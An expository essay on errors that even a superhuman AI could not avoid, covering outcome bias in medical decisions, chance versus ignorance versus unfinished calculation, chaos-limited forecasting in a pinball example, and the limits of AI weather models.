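# Errors that superhuman AI could not avoid: chance, missing data and actions with only one try

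## Errors that a perfect reasoner would still make

A superhuman AI is a system that outperforms the best humans at most cognitive tasks. However well it reasons, physics still constrains it and it has only the evidence that people and instruments have gathered, so some of its mistakes would come from its situation and not from faulty reasoning. Such a system can do harm by being wrong even if its aims are good, though much of the worry about these systems concerns their aims. Medicine already contains clear examples of such mistakes, and people have long asked how many of them greater intelligence could prevent.

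Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, wrote a case to test whether people can tell a bad decision from a bad outcome. A 55-year-old man with a heart condition has had to leave a job he enjoys because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of the people who have the operation die from it. His physician decides to go ahead, and the man dies.

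On the figures given, the decision was sound. Without surgery, the man can expect ten more years, in pain. Even if the age of 70 applies only to patients who survive the operation, surgery offers him 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 years on average. A patient who especially feared dying on the operating table might reasonably decline, but the physician's choice was not reckless. Baron and Hershey quote the psychologist Ward Edwards: "A good decision cannot guarantee a good outcome." The physician knew about the 8% risk of death beforehand, so the man's death does not change the assessment of the decision.

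People accept that a good decision can turn out badly, but they still judge decisions partly by their outcomes. Baron and Hershey gave 20 students a set of medical decisions, each with the relevant odds, and asked them to rate the thinking on a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct). A physician's bypass decision averaged 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched pairs of cases, a good outcome added 0.70 points to the rating. The sample was small, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a pre-registered replication with 692 online participants, also found that outcomes affected ratings.

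The opposite combination, bad judgement with a happy ending, is just as possible. In another of the 1988 cases a physician orders a test so inaccurate that the right treatment is the same whatever the test shows. Ordering it is a mistake, and it stays a mistake when the patient recovers. (The students approved of the test, with average ratings of 1.15 when the treatment worked and 1.20 when it failed.)

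Outcomes can still sometimes help in judging a decision. As Baron and Hershey point out, someone who cannot see what the decision-maker knew may reasonably treat a disaster as a hint of bad thinking. People watching a superhuman AI would often be in that position, and when a plan failed they would have trouble telling bad luck from bad reasoning. In a series of similar decisions, each result can also be used to correct the estimated odds for the next, but the result of a single decision comes too late to improve it.

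### What better thinking can remove

An ideal reasoner is an imagined agent that draws every valid conclusion from its evidence, which would take more calculation than any physical machine could do. Better thinking can remove an error if the ideal reasoner, with the same evidence, would have avoided it. For example, the ideal reasoner would not order the worthless test, read 8% as 0.8%, or overlook a drug interaction that follows from two facts in the patient's file.

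A perfect reasoner would still recommend the bypass, and about 8% of its patients would die. If it made this correct choice for ten such patients, it would have a 57% chance of losing at least one (1 − 0.92¹⁰, if the cases are independent), the same as a surgeon who made the same choice.

Only more information could lower the 8%, for instance an examination that identifies the patients whom the operation would kill. Whether such an examination is possible depends on how much of the 8% is chance that would remain even if we knew everything knowable about the patient (aleatoric uncertainty) and how much is ignorance that better information could reduce (epistemic uncertainty). The 8% is itself information, gained by operating on earlier patients and counting how many died. Without those records, an ideal reasoner could at best have estimated it.

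If a perfect reasoner could not avoid an error, neither could a superhuman AI with the same evidence. The AI can also make errors that a perfect reasoner would avoid, because it has limited time and hardware and will not work out everything that follows from what it knows.

Avoidable and unavoidable errors can both cause a competence failure, which is harm that comes from a wrong belief or a failed plan rather than from bad aims. A friend who sends you to a bridge without knowing it closed last week has made this kind of error, unlike a stranger who sends you there for amusement. The term doesn't imply blame, so it applies to an unlucky surgeon as well as a careless one.

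### Learning from results, and situations that prevent it

People become competent mostly by trying things and correcting their mistakes, so how well they do depends a good deal on whether the situation allows correction. Correction requires feedback, which is information about how an action turned out that arrives in time to change the next one. A cook gets feedback by tasting the soup while it simmers, but not by posting a recipe to a stranger who never replies.

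*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, by Sotala, reviews evidence on how much expertise depends on feedback. Research on professional judgement has found that weather forecasters, test pilots and chess masters perform well, while stockbrokers, parole officers and intelligence analysts perform poorly. Forecasters face the same task every day and soon learn whether it rained, whereas analysts get a different puzzle each time and may never learn the answer. This evidence concerns people, and a machine might learn more from each result than a person can, but it cannot learn from results it never receives.

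Even a long record of feedback can stop being a guide in an unprecedented regime, which is a set of conditions that the available data do not cover. For a driver with twenty years of practice in a hot country, the first icy road is such a regime. Skill at applying a theory does not extend the range of conditions in which people have tested it, and *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) gives the general rule that a theory deserves trust only within that range.

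An irreversible action, such as felling a very old oak, is one whose effects nobody can undo without unacceptable expense or harm. A one-shot situation is a decision where the first real attempt settles the outcome, so trial and error is impossible. A eulogy is a mild case because the speaker can rehearse it but delivers it to the mourners only once.

Irreversible actions and one-shot situations often occur together, but not always. A forester who fells hundreds of trees cannot put any of them back, but learns from each one. The bypass operation is both irreversible and one-shot for the patient. For the surgeon, it is one case in a series, and the 8% came from that series.

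### How far people are from the ceiling

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at a single instant, and that could analyse all of it. He wrote that "nothing would be uncertain" to this intelligence. Laplace thought the human mind would always remain infinitely far from it.

Laplace's imagined intelligence has complete data and unlimited power of analysis. The ideal reasoner has only the power of analysis, and a superhuman AI has a finite amount of it. Laplace's picture therefore tells us little about what a very intelligent system could do with ordinary, patchy evidence. Heninger and Johnson still list it as one reason people expect a superintelligence to excel at everything. On this view, if the world is as regular as Laplace supposed, a good enough mind should be able to exploit that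 regularity.

Some sceptics argue that the world is so hard to predict that, beyond some point, extra intelligence helps very little, because each step further into the future requires evaluating exponentially more possibilities and starting from more measurements. Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but replies that this doesn't mean humans are near them. The width of the birth canal and the brain's energy needs helped set the limits of human intelligence, and it would be a strange coincidence if extra intelligence stopped being useful at the same point.

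Sotala's empirical evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a tournament in which volunteers estimated the probabilities of political events. Its best participants, the "superforecasters", were more accurate 300 days ahead than the other participants were 100 days ahead, and they probably didn't consider vastly more factors. The limits of prediction can also change. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until modern meteorology gave forecasters reliable cues.

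The argument from biology is plausible but proves nothing about any particular task. The tournament shows that ordinary forecasters could improve a lot, but not how much the superforecasters could still improve.

Heninger and Johnson, writing for the research group AI Impacts, consider the upper limit on how well a task can be done. Their superintelligence has arbitrarily high cognitive ability and obeys the laws of physics, which makes it close to the ideal reasoner. They describe two reasons it might do little better than people. The task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, as with tic-tac-toe, or so hard that even a superintelligence cannot do it well.

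They argue that chaos, the rapid growth of tiny uncertainties, provably puts a low limit on how accurate some predictions can be. They think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable in principle, but they do not claim to have proved it. They also grant that many tasks leave much room for improvement, so their position is compatible with Sotala's.

People can have a lot of room to improve at a task even if a perfect reasoner would still make large errors at it, as forecasting scores show. On the version of the Brier scale that Sotala uses, perfect foresight scores 0, complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 2, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.5. At the end of the tournament's first year, superforecasters averaged 0.25 and other participants 0.37. By the end of the second year, the superforecasters had reached 0.07.

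Suppose the questions had been whether individual bypass patients would die in surgery, with nothing known about them beyond the 8% death rate. The ideal reasoner would answer 8% every time and get an average score of 2 × 0.08 × 0.92, or about 0.15. A forecaster who always answered 50% could improve a lot by reasoning better, but could not get the average below about 0.15.

Nobody knows the corresponding number for political questions. A score of 0.07 on questions of that kind can improve by at most 0.07, and perhaps by much less. Scores are far worse for political events three to five years away, where accuracy falls towards chance, and it is unclear how much of that decline a better reasoner could reverse.

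Sotala concludes that no AI could make a single plan that covers every possibility, but that an AI might still adapt to events faster than its human opponents. Expert game players cannot work out a winning strategy from the first move either, and they beat novices by responding better as the game develops. This is a good reply to the claim that unpredictability makes intelligence useless. But adapting requires having a next move and seeing what the last one did, so it helps much less when there is only one try.

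AI systems already outperform most experts at some kinds of forecasting. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest, for the first time. In a separate comparison, Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) found that a team of ten professionals beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a gap that chance could easily explain. Experts quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* think that AI systems remain worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the odds of a stock-market crash.

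Better thinking may well close that last gap. But small changes to the bypass case introduce errors that better thinking could not remove. Whether a patient lives may depend on chance or on chaotic processes in the body, or predicting it may require a calculation too long for anyone to finish. The hospital's records may not be enough to tell the two groups of patients apart, however many it keeps, and it may take a new physical experiment to do so. A complication may be so rare that no surgeon has ever seen it. The operation may be new, so that it is first tested on a patient who cannot come back for another attempt.

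A superhuman AI may meet such cases more often if people give more capable systems less well understood problems. The harm would depend on how well people can limit it with pilots, staged rollout and safety margins, meaning capacity beyond the calculated need in case the calculation is wrong.

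## Chance, ignorance and unfinished calculation

The 8% death rate in the bypass case reflects both chance and ignorance, but the number alone does not show how much of each. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, separate the two by comparing a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may put 50% on each answer in both cases. They could look up the word, which means head, but they could not look up how the coin will land. Uncertainty about the toss is called aleatoric, from the Latin for dice, and uncertainty about the word is called epistemic, from the Greek for knowledge.

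Real decisions often involve both chance and ignorance. Fox and Ulkumen (2011) use the example of the American raid on Osama bin Laden's compound. The uncertainty about whether he was inside was mainly epistemic, because he either was or was not there, and better spying could have shown which. The raid's success was mainly a matter of chance.

### Noise and ignorance in an urn

Suppose an urn holds red and white balls in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, notes its colour, puts it back and shakes the urn. Before each draw, a forecaster states the probability of red. Her penalty is the square of her error, counting red as 1 and white as 0. If she forecasts 0.7, her penalty is 0.09 if the ball is red and 0.49 if it is white.

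If the share of red balls is p and her forecast is m, her expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (p − m)². She does not know p, so she averages this over all the values she still considers possible. The average is smallest when m is her mean estimate of p, and it then equals:

expected squared error = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

The average of p(1 − p) is noise, the error that would remain even for someone who had counted every ball. The variance of p is uncertainty about the noise, the extra error that comes from not knowing what is in the urn. This split is specific to squared error. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) shows that the right measure of uncertainty depends on the penalty, so a forecaster who faced a logarithmic penalty would use entropy instead of variance.

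To put numbers on it, suppose that every share of red from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. The noise then averages 1/6 and the variance of p is 1/12, which gives an expected squared error of 1/4. After n draws, of which k were red, the best forecast is (k + 1)/(n + 2), so seven reds in ten draws lead to a forecast of 8/12, or 0.67. Averaged over all the ways the draws could turn out, the variance of p falls to 1/(6(n + 2)), and the whole sum becomes:

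expected squared error after n draws = 1/6 + 1/(6(n + 2))

The average error is 0.250 before any draw, 0.181 after ten draws and 0.168 after a hundred. The noise stays at 1/6, or about 0.167, throughout. The first ten draws remove five-sixths of the error that draws can remove. After a hundred, any number of further draws would lower the average by less than 0.002.

An ideal reasoner gets these scores, so a superhuman AI that saw the same draws could not beat them on average. Every figure would be twice as large on the forecasting tournament's Brier scale, which adds up the errors for both possible answers. The 1/6 is an average over possible urns, whose noise ranges from zero when all the balls are red to 0.25 when half are.

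A forecaster who has counted the balls and found half of them red will forecast 50%, as will one who has never seen a draw, so both have an expected error of 0.25. More draws would help only the second forecaster. This difference matters a good deal to someone who can wait, decline or find out more, though Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that it may not matter to someone who has to decide at once.

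Ignorance can also make outcomes depend on one another. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) warn in *Aleatory or epistemic?* that engineers may overlook this dependence if their model gets the type of uncertainty wrong. For someone who knows that the urn is half red, the probability that the next ten balls are all red is 1 in 1,024. For someone who has seen no draws and thinks every share of red equally likely, it is 1 in 11, because the urn may be nearly all red. For the same reason, if ten hospitals buy a new kind of pump and nobody knows how often it fails, the risk that all ten pumps fail is higher.

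It is easy to make the same mistake when estimating the reliability of an AI agent, a system that uses a language model to carry out tasks in many steps. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a two-step task in which each step succeeds half the time. Multiplying the two figures gives a success rate of a quarter for the whole task, which is correct only if the steps are independent. The true rate is a half if one hidden cause makes both steps succeed or both fail, and zero if whatever helps one step ruins the other. In both cases, the agent's confidence in each step can be perfectly accurate.

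### How measurement moves the line

The coin is the standard example of pure chance, but its status depends on who is watching. Hüllermeier and Waegeman say that no further information could reduce the uncertainty of a toss, and allow one exception for Laplace's all-knowing intelligence. Much less than that is enough to get started. Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, collected 350,757 flips and found the tendency that their title describes, so a bettor who sees which side faces up before the toss has an edge over one who does not. (The order of the authors' names mostly follows how many flips each contributed.)

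Someone who could measure the throw itself would predict the coin better still. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) uses the coin to argue that "aleatoric" and "epistemic" have a clear meaning only within a particular model. Once an observer knows the coin's full physical state, uncertainty that was aleatoric becomes epistemic, so the boundary between the two depends on the measuring equipment available.

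The urn works the same way. The noise of 1/6 is a lower limit on error for people who see only the colours of earlier balls. If red balls are slightly heavier and the forecaster may weigh each ball before she guesses, that limit disappears. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make this point with two groups of cases that overlap on one measurement but separate completely when the learner adds a second. Aleatoric uncertainty therefore has to be defined relative to a description of the problem, as the uncertainty that remains when everything knowable within that description is known.

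Nobody knows how much chance would be left for an observer who could measure everything. A perfect survey of the rock might be enough to predict the date of the next large earthquake, or the date might depend on microscopic events that are truly random. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen avoid this question by defining uncertainty in practical terms. They call it epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it, by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if she sees none. The distinction helps an engineer decide where to direct effort. But it also means that an analyst may attribute something to chance only because she could think of nothing to measure, when a more capable analyst, human or machine, might think of something.

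Even a good description of chance is partly guesswork. In *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, Li gives the example of wind on a building. The wind varies at random, but engineers use historical records to estimate how it varies, so their model improves as the records grow.

### Proposals to replace the two labels

Machine-learning researchers borrowed the two terms from statistics and engineering. Several recent papers argue that the terms are no longer adequate for the field, especially for language-model agents, but they raise different objections and propose different replacements.

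*Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) shows that popular definitions of epistemic uncertainty contradict each other. Suppose a learner has concluded that a coin lands either always heads or always tails, but cannot tell which. Its epistemic uncertainty is as high as it can be if that means disagreement among the remaining explanations, but close to zero if it means the number of explanations left. Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty have also been hard to measure separately. In tests the paper cites, estimates of the two rose and fell almost together, with rank correlations from 0.8 to 0.999.

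Reducible and irreducible uncertainty are also hard to separate in conversation. For example, a user might ask a chatbot when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country. The ambiguity is irreducible given only the words typed so far, but it is also reducible because the chatbot can ask which country the user means. Kirchhof and colleagues want researchers to study incomplete requests as a separate problem and work out which follow-up questions a system should ask. They also want systems to explain in words what they are unsure about and what would help. They grant that the old terms still convey a rough idea and are useful for choosing training data, provided that authors define them.

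Nguyen-Hien and colleagues would keep the word "epistemic" and define it as any uncertainty that an experiment could remove. An experiment can be as simple as asking the user a question. The system scores each possible experiment by how much it expects the result to reduce its uncertainty. For the film question, asking about the country would score well, but asking about the user's age would not. The method gives a scored list of things to try instead of a single verdict of "reducible", but it can only rank experiments that somebody has put on the list.

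Bickford Smith and colleagues start from a decision that someone has to make and the loss that follows from getting it wrong. They define uncertainty as the loss a person expects when she acts as well as her beliefs allow, and its reducible part as the amount by which new data would lower that expected loss. To calculate the reducible part, she has to specify the loss, the learning method and how the data will be gathered, and changing any of these can change how much of the uncertainty counts as reducible. Since nobody has unlimited data, they suggest estimating how far a realistic amount would lower the expected loss.

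They also distinguish a model's uncertainty from its accuracy, which can be measured only by comparing the model with something outside it. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) includes that comparison in the sum by adding a term for bias to the terms for uncertainty. The urn calculation needed no bias term because its assumptions were true by stipulation. If someone were secretly swapping the balls between draws, the forecaster's formula would still give an error of 0.168 after a hundred draws, and that figure could be badly wrong.

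Lin and colleagues keep the two old categories and add three that are specific to agents: unreliable tools and surroundings, errors that build up from step to step, and errors that one agent passes to another. An agent should ask the user about an unclear request, search for a missing fact, and check a doubtful search result against a second source. Lin and colleagues also explain why a single language model is poor at telling ignorance from noise. The usual formula measures ignorance by the disagreement among all the models that fit the data. A deployed system is only one model, so there is no disagreement to measure, and the formula counts all its uncertainty as noise, even when the uncertainty comes from a missing fact.

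The objection that matters most for the limits of intelligence is a proof in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026), which uses a case that amounts to two urns. One is half red. A hidden coin toss has decided whether the other holds only red balls or only white ones. The forecaster may draw from the half-red urn as often as she likes before predicting the colour of a ball drawn from the other. All her uncertainty about that ball is ignorance, since anyone who saw the coin would have none. Yet even a million draws from the half-red urn would not reduce this uncertainty, which a single draw from the other urn would remove.

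Textbooks commonly define epistemic uncertainty as the part of uncertainty that more data removes. In this case, more data of the usual sort removes none of the uncertainty, yet the standard formula classes all of it as epistemic. Young proves that no classification can satisfy both the definition and the formula, and proposes dividing epistemic uncertainty into the part that more of the same data would reduce and the part that only data from a different source would reduce.

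Young shows that if a fraction η of the data comes from the relevant source, a learner needs on the order of 1/η observations before the collection is likely to be of much use. For example, if one medical record in ten thousand concerns the kind of patient in question, a collection of a thousand records will probably contain no such patient. People face the same problem with many questions about cause and effect, where they have plenty of data from the wrong source.

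These papers preserve the distinction between chance and ignorance, but they show that "reducible" means little unless we specify by whom, with what data and with which instruments. Once we do, the terms "chance" and "ignorance" are good enough for asking what a superhuman AI could and could not know. Young's case is also a proven limit, though only for problems with the same structure. An ideal reasoner confined to the half-red urn would be as ignorant as anyone else.

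### Known rules, unknown consequences

Computational uncertainty is uncertainty about a consequence that follows from known facts but that nobody has worked out. For example, a reader without pencil or calculator might give each digit a one-in-ten chance of being the fifth from the left in the product 7,316,948 × 4,902,357. The two numbers and the rules of multiplication fix the answer, so nothing is random and no fact is missing. The digit is 0, which the reader could find with a few minutes of arithmetic.

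Unlike an ideal reasoner, a superhuman AI would need time to calculate, so some of its uncertainty would come from unfinished calculations. If a decision is due before a calculation is finished, the AI has to guess the result, much as it would guess the outcome of a coin toss.

Chess is a larger example. *The Structure of Opacity*, a 2025 essay on what a superintelligence could not answer, describes it as a small world whose every rule people wrote. A table giving the true value of every position exists in principle, but it would be astronomically large, so chess programs search by trying out moves and replies. The essay discusses whether some compact formula could judge a position without searching, and cites a 2024 experiment at Google DeepMind. Researchers there trained a 270-million-parameter network on evaluations from Stockfish, a leading chess program. Without looking ahead, the network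 reached a rating near 2900 in online blitz games, which is grandmaster level, but it remained weaker than Stockfish.

The essay treats this result as evidence that a compact evaluator is still far off. But the result also shows how much calculation a good shortcut can save, and a single network of one size doesn't rule out a better network.

Long simulations raise the same problem. The essay imagines a superintelligence that has found the exact laws of physics and points out that it would have the rules without all of their consequences. Some consequences are cheap. Nobody tracks every molecule in a gas to estimate its pressure, because averages are enough. To learn which molecule will strike a certain patch of glass at noon, however, one would have to follow the collisions step by step. (One would also need impossibly exact starting positions, since small measurement errors grow, but that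 is a shortage of information and would remain even if calculation were free.)

Some processes may have no possible shortcut. Computational irreducibility is the claim that, for a given process, there is no faster way to learn the outcome than to run the process or simulate each of its steps. This is a strong claim because it covers methods that nobody has invented yet. For example, the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 is half of 1,000,000 times 1,000,001. Before people found this formula, they could easily have thought that the only way to get the sum was to do about a million additions.

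Rice's theorem implies that no single procedure can correctly answer, for every program, a given non-trivial question about what that program computes. So no machine, however intelligent, could have a method that always detects whether a shortcut exists. But the theorem does not settle whether a particular program has a shortcut. Showing that it has none requires proving that every possible method needs at least a certain number of steps, and such proofs are among the hardest in mathematics. The most famous open problem of this kind is whether P equals NP, meaning whether every puzzle whose solution is quick to check is also quick to solve. Most experts expect the answer to be no, but nobody has proved it.

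The expectation that a market, a living body or the weather is irreducible usually rests on failed searches for a shortcut. The essay acknowledges this and presents its view as a bet that a superintelligence would keep meeting problems without shortcuts. The bet is plausible, but it doesn't prove a limit on what such a system could predict about markets, bodies or the weather. A more capable reasoner would probably find shortcuts that people have missed. It might also spend a long time looking for one that doesn't exist, because it couldn't know beforehand whether there was one.

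The same event can involve all three kinds of uncertainty for different people. An online card game shuffles its deck with a program that turns a secret starting number into a sequence that looks random. To a player, the next card is chance. An engineer who knows the program but not the starting number is missing a fact. If she learns the number, she only has to run the program to calculate the next card. In the table below, faster computers count as more thinking.

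| Kind of uncertainty | More thinking | More data | Better instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric: the colour of the next ball from an urn whose contents are known | Gets the odds right but leaves the outcome as uncertain as before | No effect, if the data are of the kind the description already covers | Can turn some of it into epistemic uncertainty by measuring something new, such as the weight of the ball |
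| Epistemic: the share of red balls in the urn | Draws more from the evidence at hand but adds none | Reduces it if the data bear on the question; draws from the wrong urn do not help | Can reach facts that more of the old data would never reveal |
| Computational: the true value of a chess position | Reduces it, as far as time and hardware allow, and may find a shortcut | Usually little, though stored results can replace some of the work | No effect on the calculation, though observing a real process can sometimes replace simulating it |

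## How chaos limits prediction

The engineer in the card-game example can calculate every card because she can know the secret starting number exactly. Nobody can know the position of a physical object exactly, but often this hardly matters. If you misjudge a train's speed by 1%, your estimate of how far it has gone is also off by about 1%. In a chaotic system, however, a small error at the start keeps multiplying until it ruins the prediction, even if the forecaster knows every law involved and calculates perfectly.

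### The forecast horizon

Suppose that a forecaster's first measurement is off by a small amount d₀, and that the error grows by the same factor in every unit of time. After a time t, the error is:

d(t) = d₀ × e^(λt)

Here e is about 2.718, and λ (lambda) is the growth rate, which mathematicians call the Lyapunov exponent. The forecast stays useful until the error reaches D, the largest error its user can tolerate. Setting d₀ × e^(λT) equal to D and taking logarithms gives the forecast horizon T:

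T = (1/λ) × ln(D/d₀)

The length of a forecast grows only with the logarithm of the first measurement's precision, so longer forecasts need far more precise measurements. If the error doubles every day and the user can tolerate about a thousand times the initial error, the forecast lasts ten days. A twenty-day forecast would need a first measurement a thousand times more precise, and a thirty-day forecast would need one a million times more precise.

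A superhuman AI might design better instruments, which would lower the initial error d₀, or find a plan that works with a rougher forecast, which would raise the tolerable error D. But it could not lower the error growth rate λ by thinking harder, because λ is a property of the system it is trying to predict.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023), writing for AI Impacts, gives the example of a simplified pinball table. Three disks, each with a radius of 2 cm, stand in a triangle with 5 cm gaps between them. The table is flat and frictionless, and the ball loses no speed when it bounces. The player wants to keep the ball among the disks for as long as possible.

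Imagine two launches that differ slightly, so that the second ball travels a tiny distance d to one side of the first. Because the disk is round, the second ball hits a part of its surface that faces a slightly different way. The difference in angle is at least d/R, where R is the disk's radius. Reflection doubles it, so the two paths diverge by an angle of at least 2d/R. By the time the balls have crossed the gap L to the next disk, the distance between them is at least:

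L × 2d/R = 5 × 2d/2 = 5d

The error therefore grows at least fivefold with each bounce, which makes λ at least ln 5, or 1.61 per bounce. Once it reaches 2 cm, one ball may hit a disk in the middle while the other misses it altogether. With 2 cm as the tolerated error, the formula gives these horizons:

| Error in the starting position | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.3 |
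| 0.1 micrometres (a thousand times smaller) | 7.6 |
| 0.1 nanometres (about the width of an atom) | 11.9 |
| A thousandth of the width of an atom | 16.2 |

Placing the ball a thousand times more precisely makes only about four more bounces predictable. Heninger argues that nobody can place a ball more precisely than to within the width of an atom, so no intelligence could predict more than about 12 bounces. He bases this partly on Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely an object's position and speed can both be fixed. For a steel ball of 80 grams, that principle alone would allow precision ten million times finer, which by a rough calculation adds only ten bounces, for a total of about 22. Heat and vibration would probably spoil the aim much sooner.

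But skilled players can keep a real pinball in play for far longer than 12 bounces. Heninger explains that they catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers, and avoid the parts of the table where its motion is chaotic. He concludes that chaos still limits a player's abilities. His calculation shows a limit on how far ahead anyone can predict an untouched ball, but it doesn't show a limit on the score, because a good player rarely needs to predict that far.

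Fast correction can work even among the disks. Suppose a machine could measure the ball's position to within 0.1 mm after each bounce and nudge the ball back on course with the same precision. The error would grow to about 0.5 mm by the next bounce, and the machine would then cut it back to 0.1 mm. The error would never get near 2 cm, so the ball could stay among the disks for as long as the machine kept working. The nudges could be gentle because chaos magnifies their effects along with the errors.

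This method needs a sensor, a way to push the ball, and enough time between bounces to use both. If the machine can only launch the ball, the limit of about 12 bounces applies again. Whether a superhuman AI could overcome chaos would therefore depend partly on how often it could observe and act, so a slower system that reasons better might do worse than a fast, simple one.

### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

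Nobody can steer the atmosphere, so people depend on forecasting it. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the well-known two-week limit on forecasts to a 1966 report by the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues. In an early computer model of the atmosphere, errors doubled every five days, and extrapolating from this gave a limit of about two weeks.

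In 1969 Edward Lorenz, a founder of chaos theory, gave a stronger argument for such a limit. In the pinball case, every thousandfold improvement in measurement adds the same number of predictable bounces, so prediction could extend indefinitely if measurement could improve forever. Lorenz used a simplified model of turbulence to argue that small disturbances in the atmosphere grow faster than large ones, so each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before. To take invented numbers, if the first tenfold improvement added eight days, the next four, the next two and so on, the total gain would never exceed sixteen days.

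Later simulations with detailed physics supported the idea. Tiny errors first grow in storm clouds, where rising moist air releases heat, and within 6 to 12 hours they can completely change the pattern of clouds. The disturbance then spreads outwards and alters large weather systems. Many researchers use "butterfly effect" only for this process, in which smaller errors grow faster, and use "chaos" for ordinary sensitivity to the starting point.

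Today's forecasts have not reached this limit. Selz and Craig (2026) report in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* that errors in the estimated starting state are still large enough to disturb the big weather systems directly. The butterfly effect would dominate only once those errors fell to about a tenth of their present size. A 2019 study that Vonich and Hakim cite estimated that a tenfold reduction would extend useful forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days.

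### What AI weather models can do

Traditional forecasting programs solve equations for the motion of air and moisture. Newer AI models are neural networks trained on about 40 years of past weather, mostly from a record called ERA5, which combines observations with a physics model. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models outperform the best physics-based ones on many common measures for forecasts up to two weeks ahead, while using a tiny fraction of the computing power. In the paper's tests, Pangu-Weather, one of the first successful AI models, made useful forecasts up to 9.3 days ahead, based on a standard measure of how well a forecast matches the actual pattern of air pressure.

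Neural networks can learn to forecast the weather from past records, though some experts had doubted this was possible. One estimate put the amount of data required at 10³⁰ years, far longer than the age of the universe. That figure was for a forecaster who searches the records for a day that closely resembles today and sees what happened next. Neural networks don't need such a close match, and can even learn from similar events in other parts of the world. People had mistaken the limits of one method for a limit on learning from data.

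AI weather models do much worse beyond two weeks. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine leading models for a simulated year and found that they often became unstable. Some produced impossible values, some drifted from a realistic climate, and some stopped following the seasonal cycle.

Forecasters can still make useful predictions about later weeks if they give up detail. They may be able to tell a farmer whether next month will be unusually dry, because that can depend on slow changes such as the warming of an ocean. Dong and Mengaldo (2026), in *S2S-JEPA*, trained a model to predict only the slowly changing parts of the weather. It roughly matched the leading physics-based system, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, and beat it on several measures five to six weeks ahead. The model in *Long-Range Distillation*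 (2025) reached a similar standard by training on more than 10,000 years of weather simulated by another AI model and learning to forecast weeks ahead in one step. In terms of the horizon formula, both approaches forecast quantities whose uncertainty grows more slowly.

### A forecast that worked for a month

Vonich and Hakim used the AI model GraphCast to test the two-week limit. They started a forecast from the ERA5 record of a past day, compared it with the weather that followed, and calculated how to change the starting state to make the forecast more accurate. They repeated this many times for each of 732 starting times in 2020. Their changes were about as large as the usual errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state.

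At ten days, the adjusted forecasts had 86% less squared error on average, and each of the 732 had at least 77% less. For 61 of the starting times, Vonich and Hakim fitted the forecast to 32 days of weather. These forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and kept some skill until day 33. Vonich and Hakim argue that no starting state should have produced such forecasts if small errors erased all predictability within two weeks. They suggest that the small, fast disturbances may have only a weak effect on large weather systems.

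The method requires data on the weather it is "forecasting", so it can't be used for real forecasts, as Vonich and Hakim acknowledge. This also makes the result hard to interpret. Someone who knows where a pinball ended up can search for a launch that takes a simulated ball to the same place, but finding one doesn't prove that the real ball started that way. The adjusted start may instead compensate for mistakes in the simulation.

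There is evidence that some of this happened. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather, its error on day four fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they left the starting state alone and made small changes to GraphCast instead. Over ten days this cut the error by 76%, almost the same as the 79% from changing only the starting state. Researchers therefore can't tell from a good fit whether the starting state or the model was at fault.

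Vonich and Hakim also tried accepting changes to the starting state only if they improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts too. These changes alone reduced GraphCast's error by 31% and Pangu-Weather's by 21%, which suggests that better starting states could bring real but much smaller gains. Vonich and Hakim now say their later results make it less certain that the 30-day forecasts reveal a longer natural limit.

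### Models without a butterfly effect

Another reason for caution is that tiny errors do not grow in AI weather models as they do in physics-based ones. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, an early test of Pangu-Weather, Selz and Craig (2023) started several forecasts from states that differed by only a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. After three days, Pangu-Weather had underestimated the variance in winds across the forecasts by about five orders of magnitude compared with a physics-based model.

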